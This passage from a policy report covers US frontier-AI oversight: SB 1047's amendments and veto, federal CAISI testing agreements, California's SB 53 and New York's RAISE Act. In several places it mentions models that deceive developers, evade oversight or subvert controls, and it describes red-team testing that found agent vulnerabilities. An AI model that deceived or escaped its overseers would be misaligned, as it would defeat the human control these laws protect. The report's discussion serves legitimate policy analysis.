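With the division gone, developers would no longer have had to file full protocols and audit reports with a state office. They would have published redacted versions instead, so the public would have seen more than under the earlier text. Developers would have given the state full copies only when the Attorney General asked for them.

The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The June version had put no such condition on penalties but, according to the privacy committee's summary, had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or imminent risk. The enrolled bill listed injunctions without any condition. Calvin said that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, which would be hard to show for a missed audit. Anthropic, however, thought the Attorney General could use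 injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, and they overlap considerably with its letter. But Anthropic may not have caused every change, since the bill had other critics. The Chamber of Commerce had also complained about criminal liability, and Calvin attributed the end of the Frontier Model Division to unnamed stakeholders who feared "excessive institutional overhead".

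Anthropic also did not get several of the changes it wanted. It had asked for 15 days to report incidents, but the deadline stayed at 72 hours. Cloud providers still had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. In its July letter, Anthropic did not ask legislators to remove the third-party audit, which stayed in the bill with binding rules for auditors and civil penalties for any who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

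### The case for the bill

Supporters of the bill could point to the voluntary commitments of 2023 and the safety frameworks several developers had adopted. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) acknowledged that some companies had no such framework and others were vague about theirs. It added that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. The bill would have required every covered developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it said it was not certain.

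Wiener made a similar argument when OpenAI opposed the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), his office noted that OpenAI had not criticised any provision. He took this as an acknowledgement that testing a very powerful model before release was reasonable. The privacy committee likewise called the risk assessments broadly consistent with what developers already claimed to do, and stressed that the bill would affect only models costing more than $100 million to train.

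Wiener also argued for acting early, saying that legislators tended to wait for technology to do harm and then regret it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill. A rule that applies only after a catastrophe can compensate victims and deter other developers, but it gives officials no information beforehand.

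### The case against it

The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. It said the bill would penalize developers for failing to foresee what other people did with their models, and that its requirements were vague and perhaps technically impossible to meet. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's technological lead. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, expected the bill to entrench the largest companies.

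The argument about other people's misuse was most serious for developers who publish their model weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. Under the June version of the bill, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The privacy committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety for all fine-tuning below that threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 had been trained on about 13 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), while OpenAI said that fine-tuning on the equivalent of roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour.

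The enrolled bill partly addressed this concern. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, and the developer was not responsible for harms that its model had not caused or materially enabled. But before publishing the weights, the developer still had to consider what modified copies might do. That was a sensible precaution if a model could help someone cause mass casualties, but if the danger was speculative, as many opponents believed in 2024, the duty discouraged open publication for little benefit.

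Brookings, a Washington think tank, rebutted some critics' claim that developers could go to prison for a mistake in their safety filings. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest error would not have qualified. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty for perjury.

Anthropic raised the objection most relevant to access when it warned in its August letter that poorly designed rules could lead audits away from "the core safety aspects of the bill". A state agency would write those rules, and auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement in the bill, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. Anthropic recommended third-party auditors in the same letter as one way to keep regulation adaptable, so its concern was who would set the auditors' criteria and how, rather than outside audits themselves.

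### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) first objected to the coverage tests. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He was right that the bill could not cover those models, since the Government Operations Agency had no power to lower the $100 million threshold. His objection supports covering more models, but it does not show that auditing the largest ones would have been a mistake.

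His second objection was that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. The Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument. Judging a system by its use is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical system, but it suits the harms in SB 1047 less well. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot, and testing before release is meant to detect that ability before anyone decides where to use the model.

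Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and to keep pace with the technology. The annual review of the compute thresholds partly met these aims, although the fixed cost test limited what a review could achieve.

None of these reasons concerned audits or access. Newsom did not mention the third-party audit, the test records, the Attorney General's right to unredacted documents or the incident reports, and he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only when describing the bill. The veto therefore cannot be read as either approval or rejection of these provisions. He agreed with Wiener on related points, writing that safety protocols "must be adopted", that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a state-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act.

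In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight of large corporations. The same month, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which Wiener's office later cited as background to SB 53, the senator's next attempt at AI legislation.

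## Testing by agreement with the federal institute, 2024 to May 2026

On 29 August 2024, a month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the federal government announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The Biden administration had set up the institute in 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. No law required developers to allow this testing, and NIST has no general power to regulate companies, so the institute needed their consent to test unreleased models.

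### The agreements of August 2024

Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

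*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. A developer would therefore have faced no legal penalty for holding back a model. NIST's announcement also did not define a "major new model" or specify who would decide whether a model was one. The voluntary commitments of 2023 had the same gap.

The agreements let officials use unreleased models, which neither Executive Order 14110 nor SB 1047 did. Government scientists could run their own tests and look for problems the developer had missed.

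### The national security memorandum of October 2024

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's primary point of contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, before and after release. The memorandum gave instructions to federal agencies and imposed no duty on developers. It told the institute to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests had to assess whether a model could:

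- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

Before the model's release, the institute would share its findings and any appropriate mitigations with the developer and the president's national security adviser. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass that finding and any recommendations to the developer. The institute had no power to order a fix or delay a release.

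Under the memorandum, the institute would lead unclassified tests, and the National Security Agency would develop classified tests of offensive cyber capabilities. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. Some of this work has to be classified because a realistic test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may involve secret information.

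The Department of Energy had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at a suitable level of classification. Where appropriate, it would also test a fine-tuned or otherwise modified version to see whether an adversary could make the model more dangerous. The 30-day limit did not oblige any company to supply a model or to wait for the result.

### From safety institute to CAISI

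The testing agreements outlasted Executive Order 14110, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations" had long been "used under the guise of national security".

Despite this criticism, Lutnick kept the testing programme. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had also listed system autonomy and, where appropriate, risks to civil rights, but Lutnick mentioned neither. He put more weight on foreign competition, telling CAISI to compare American models with those of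 adversaries and to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in adversaries' products.

The following month the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Other agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons would help. According to the plan, American models led the world, so the dangers found in them would probably show what foreign adversaries would soon have. This reasoning supports testing a model even if the government completely trusts its developer.

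The plan gave CAISI no new legal power. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations, but said its evaluations might eventually prompt regulators to do so.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the agreements provided for testing before release and built on earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also renegotiated their 2024 agreements, and that all five major frontier developers now took part. That count leaves out Amazon and Meta, which had both accepted the voluntary commitments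 of July 2023.

The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May the link to it led to an error message and later to CAISI's own website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the department had given no explanation and that, according to its sources, CAISI was still testing frontier models.

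NIST announced the 2024 and 2026 agreements without releasing their texts. Its announcements leave many of the terms unknown:

| Term | What NIST announced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access before and after release | How long before release testers get a model |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether any agreement requires this |
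| Depth of access | The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments | Whether testers can examine a model's internals or hold its weights |
| Confidentiality | Evaluators from across government may take part | What officials may share, and how they must protect trade secrets |
| Publication | No terms | Whether a developer can block or edit a report |
| Withdrawal | No terms | Whether a developer must give notice, and what happens to the test data |

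The term on safeguards is particularly important because a version without safeguards lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who got round them or stole the weights. NIST said that developers "frequently" provide such versions, but this does not give the government a right to them, and NIST did not say which developers do so.

Support for classified testing also appears to widen CAISI's role, since Lutnick had mentioned only unclassified evaluations in his statement. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, through which evaluators regularly give feedback.

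### What the tests found

NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure may include both tests before release and assessments afterwards, since the announcement described both. It does not show how many models CAISI tested, how long the tests took or how often a developer changed something as a result.

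Companies have made some results public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary work with the two governments. CAISI first tested OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and the work later grew to include red-team testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers found new security vulnerabilities in the product and OpenAI fixed them rapidly, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI Partnership Strengthens AI Security Through Joint Red-Teaming* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post.

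This test looked for security flaws that could let an attacker turn an agent against the person using it. The tests in Biden's memorandum were of a different kind, meant to tell the government about dangers to the public, such as whether a model can help make a weapon. Finding security flaws has obvious commercial value to the developer, which may explain why companies are willing to talk about this work.

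Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar relationship that began with consultations and developed into continuing tests, with access to the company's systems at various stages of development. NIST said that CAISI had helped both companies identify security issues and that both had made concrete improvements as a result.

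These accounts are good evidence that the testing found real faults, because the companies had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products. They are weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, since the companies chose what to disclose. CAISI also worked alongside the UK institute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies left out. Outsiders have little chance of checking this, especially since June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

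### A center without a statute

Congress has passed no law that creates CAISI or assigns it the job of testing models. Its tasks come from the executive branch, which can change them without a vote. Lutnick changed the institute's name and priorities by announcement. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

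The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced on 26 February 2026, is the main Senate proposal to give the center a basis in law. The Senate Commerce Committee passed an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but it did not become law. The 2026 bill would require NIST to establish the center within 90 days of enactment, after which only an act of Congress could abolish it.

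The bill would keep testing voluntary. The center would assess AI systems "using publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and support red-team testing. The center's stated mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The bill does not require anyone to submit a model and sets no penalty for refusing, and it states that it gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

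It would, however, create strong confidentiality rules. The company supplying information would decide what counted as confidential. Only that company and the center would have access to the confidential material, and nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request. The director could publish aggregated information with identifying details removed.

Such protection could encourage companies to share more, but it could also make the testing less useful to the rest of the government. At present, evaluators from several agencies may take part in CAISI's tests. If a developer marked its model and the results as confidential, the bill's wording could keep both from the weapons experts at the Department of Energy, unless the developer agreed to deal with that department separately. The wording could also prevent CAISI from naming a model in a public warning.

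The House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would also write the center into law. The House Science Committee considered it in late June 2026. According to Transformer, the bill would largely preserve what the center already does and order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Neither bill had become law when Transformer wrote about the center in July.

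### Agreement or compulsion

Supporters of testing by agreement can point to the depth of access that developers have granted, including models without safeguards and access during development, well before release. A statute could require the same access, but legislators would have to define in advance what a developer must hand over, and a reluctant company could comply with the wording while offering little help. Testers often need a developer's help to set up an unfinished model, for example, or to understand why it behaves oddly.

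Another advantage of agreements is that the government and a company can change them as soon as both want to, whereas Congress would have to amend a law and an agency would have to put a rule change through public notice and comment. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. A company that trusts testers to give useful advice may also tell them its own doubts about a model, while one that expects a fine or a ban on release has a reason to disclose as little as it can.

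One objection to voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse to take part, or leave when the testing becomes inconvenient. George Mason University's Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience warned in its analysis of Biden's memorandum that participation could be uneven, because companies would weigh its benefits against competitive pressure. A developer racing to release a model before a rival has the strongest reason to skip a test that might cause delay. The testers also have a reason to avoid upsetting companies whose cooperation they will need again.

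The good results so far come from developers that chose to cooperate, so they are weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave. Some of that cooperation may also depend on the possibility that the government will require it. Tom's Hardware reported that the May 2026 agreements came a day after news that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release.

A law could require every developer to provide a minimum level of access and leave deeper access to voluntary agreement. This would keep much of the flexibility, but developers could no longer refuse access entirely. It would not determine what happens after a bad test result. According to Transformer, no federal agency or AI company is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, and the center played only a peripheral part in the government's decisions about particular models in mid-2026.

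## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: transparency duties, 2025 and 2026

Federal testers depended on developers' consent, but California and New York made some disclosure compulsory. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to a state office. Neither gives officials a right to test a model. Earlier versions of both bills required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final votes.

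### The working group report of June 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, quotes the report at length and compares it with the bill.

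The report argued that developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. It drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and concluded that policymakers and outside experts needed to see developers' own risk assessments. It also recommended that incident reporting be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It said lawmakers could protect employees who report a danger even if their employer has broken no law, since a company might legally release a model in breach of its own safety policy. The report also covered models that companies use only internally, because a sufficiently capable system might deceive its developers and evade their oversight before anyone outside had seen it.

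SB 53 adopted some version of each of these ideas. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), the report also recommended third-party audits and described "transparency and independent risk assessment" as essential for aligning commercial incentives with public welfare. California enacted the transparency part of that advice but not the independent assessment.

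### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any computation the developer later uses to fine-tune or otherwise modify the model counts towards the total. Unlike SB 1047's definition, this one has no cost test. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties fall on large frontier developers.

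Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
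- evades the control of its developer or user.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The working group had made the same point and called general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable". The final law partly addresses this objection by placing basic duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But a company that trains a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

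### What developers must disclose in California

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the law. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and manages risks from its own use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

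SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, without setting a standard for any of them. The privacy committee said that companies simply had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer must therefore address outside assessment in its framework, but the law doesn't require it to hire an assessor.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. If none were involved, it could meet that last requirement by saying so. A system card, the technical document that many companies already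 publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed material for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request an unredacted safety protocol, but SB 53 does not.

Transparency reports cover only models a developer makes available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer must send summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers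 publish information about these assessments. The three business groups still objected to the final arrangement, arguing that quarterly reporting was unnecessary and that the office would need very strong protection against hackers and foreign governments.

### Incidents, employees and penalties under SB 53

Under SB 53, frontier developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Business groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law lets developers amend a report later.

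The definition of an incident is more restrictive than the deadline. It covers four events:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

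Only the fourth category can require a report before anyone has suffered harm. Late amendments narrowed some of the categories to events that cause harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law. This makes incident reports much less useful as a warning, because the best time to act on stolen weights is before the thief uses them.

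Employees may give officials information that their employer has not reported. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The late amendments removed contractors, including outside red-team testers and auditors, from these protections.

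The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the developer's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The business groups called the fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, which the final law does not provide.

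The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't.

### Three versions of the RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act. Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced it on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on 27 March. The legislature passed an amended version in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators replace much of its content, which they did in early 2026.

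| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Annual, with a report to the Attorney General | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalties | 5 to 15 percent of total compute costs | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Specific employee protections | Yes | None | None |

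*New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, from Whistleblower Network News, described the early version of the bill, which would have required developers to report their total annual computing costs along with the audit. Penalties for retaliation could have reached $10,000 per violation for each employee.

The June text, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing for distillation cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to a "large developer" that had spent a total of more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Accredited universities were exempt when doing academic research.

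This version would have given officials considerably more power than SB 53 does. The Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could have requested the developer's full safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It could not have deployed a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage from certain causes. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction as well as a fine.

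The June text also defined an incident more broadly than SB 53 did. A theft of weights counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. However, the text gave officials no express right to see the test records and no right to use the model.

Opponents objected mainly to the duties before release and to liability. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, argued that rigid requirements before deployment did not suit AI development, which advances through rapid testing and refinement. The letter also objected, as SB 1047's critics had, to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models. Under the version that passed, a developer would have been responsible for someone else's harmful act only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial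 factor, the act was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

### Hochul's amendments

New York governors can bargain over a bill after the legislature passes it. As MultiState explains, the governor agrees to sign in return for a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes the changes she wants. Hochul had used this method more than any predecessor, for roughly one in seven of the bills she received.

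Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

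The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the June provisions with a text based closely on California's. It uses the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue line, and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Officials lost the right to request the full protocol, and developers no longer had to keep records detailed enough for their tests to be repeated. The bill also removed the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. If Hochul's concern was vagueness, it justified rewriting "unreasonable risk", which is hard to apply to a new technology. It is a weaker reason for removing officials' access to the protocol, because that provision specified the document, the two agencies and the permitted redactions.

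Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording on frameworks differs slightly, however. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's Attorney General might therefore find it easier to argue that a vague framework breaks the law.

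Other differences are larger:

- *Incidents.* A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger matches California's.
- *The new office.* A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the act. Large developers will pay its costs in proportional shares.
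- *Registration.* A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This must name its significant owners, its offices and three contacts, along with any other information the office requires. The developer must renew it every two years or when the details change materially, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file.
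- *Internal-use summaries.* The developer can propose a schedule other than every three months, but the office has to agree to it.
- *Rules.* The office may adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements, including the delivery of frameworks to the office and information about what happened after an incident.

Registration is a little like licensing because operating without a current statement is unlawful, but the act lists no safety grounds for rejecting a statement. A developer that files the required information and pays its share therefore meets the requirement. The office's power to make rules could prove more important, for example if the office used it to obtain more detailed accounts of developers' tests. However, the act refers to reporting and publishing information and does not mention access to models.

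### How the audits disappeared

California's SB 53 originally required independent compliance audits from 2030, but the version dated 5 September 2025 removed that requirement. The privacy committee listed the removal, along with the higher revenue threshold and lower fines, among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". It did not claim that audits were unworkable, and it noted that they had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

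New York's legislators removed the audit clause from the RAISE Act shortly before passing it in June 2025. According to MultiState, the requirement had raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness for developers. They also removed the employee protections, and Bores said his office believed that New York labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. The working group published its final report within days of the vote, so New York legislators acted without its final recommendation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) noted that Hochul's amendments did not restore either provision.

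Both bills would have had auditors check whether developers complied with the law. Removing the audit requirements therefore did not take away an established right to test models, but an auditor with access to internal records could have discovered that a company had skipped a test it claimed to have run. Illinois revived the idea of compulsory audits in 2026.

The committee's analysis also shows that at least one developer supported the narrowed California bill. In a letter, Anthropic wrote that the working group had endorsed "trust but verify" and that SB 53 put this principle into practice through disclosure. Disclosure allows some verification, because readers can compare a company's statements with its visible conduct, but they can't check those statements against the company's unpublished test results.

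### What officials can obtain without consent

| | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published version | Published version; the office may require delivery |
| Risk assessments at release | Published summary | Published summary |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary | Confidential summary |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
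| Ownership and contact details | No specific duty | Disclosure statement |
| Full versions of redacted documents | No express right | No express right |
| Use of a model for testing | None | None |

Of the six levels of access, both states receive published statements and filed reports. Neither law gives officials a new power to inspect developers' records whenever they choose. Officials may have that power under other laws, as Alabama's August 2026 subpoena to OpenAI illustrates, and both statutes leave other legal duties in place. An Attorney General who sued a developer could also seek documents as evidence.

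Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and the developer adds safeguards and releases the model. California officials could learn of the finding when the public does, from the transparency report. If the developer kept the model for internal use, it would send the Office of Emergency Services a summary only if it had assessed catastrophic risk from that use, and the summary might arrive months later. The test result alone would not count as a critical safety incident.

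An official who doubted that the safeguards worked could not have the test repeated before release, and after release could only try the public version.

### Evidence of compliance

Frameworks that large developers published in 2026 are weak evidence of SB 53's effect, because several companies already had frameworks before the law existed. Anthropic told the committee in a letter that it already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. The California Legislature said much the same in the law's findings, but added that not all developers reported consistently or in sufficient detail. More specific frameworks from the companies that had previously published the least would be a better sign of success.

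The public can check some duties directly by looking for a framework on a developer's website, comparing the date of a transparency report with the model's release date, and seeing whether a changed framework comes with a justification. The confidential duties are much harder to check because outsiders generally cannot tell whether a developer sent an internal-use summary or reported an incident on time.

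Official information will also be limited. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on employee disclosures. Both reports will combine and anonymise the information, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were involved. New York's office must produce its first report in 2028.

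In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, but a researcher or campaign group that thinks a developer has broken its framework can publish the allegation.

### Can disclosure support enforcement?

The best argument for these laws is that they turn a company's promises into legal duties. Under the voluntary commitments of 2023, a developer that skipped a promised test faced no direct penalty. Under SB 53, if a large developer's framework says it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the developer releases one without that test, the Attorney General can sue. The developer can be held to its published framework, and an employee protected from retaliation may provide the evidence. Anthropic also said that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

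Disclosure can also help legislators write stricter rules later. Incident reports may show which failures recur, and published frameworks let officials compare methods before they require one. This approach is sensible while experts still disagree about how to test for some dangers, provided the reports are detailed enough to learn from.

The main objection is that each developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous, how hard to look for them and how to summarise the results. A developer could run an easy test and truthfully report that it found nothing. The ban on misleading statements would do little to prevent this, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

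Making frameworks binding can also discourage developers from making ambitious commitments. A promise to have two outside teams test every model for a month is easy to enforce, so a developer may prefer to promise that it will consider external input where appropriate, which is almost impossible to break. Under both laws, a developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can change its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days, without needing a regulator to accept those reasons. New York's office may be able to limit this problem by demanding more detail, but it would still have to rely on the developer's account of its tests.

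## Early federal bills for mandatory government evaluation, 2023 to 2025

Some members of Congress wanted federal checks on frontier models two years before California and New York passed their disclosure laws. Between September 2023 and September 2025, senators from both parties proposed a licensing system, a bill that would have let an official forbid a model's release, and a bill that would make developers take part in federal testing. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

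### The Hawley-Blumenthal framework of September 2023

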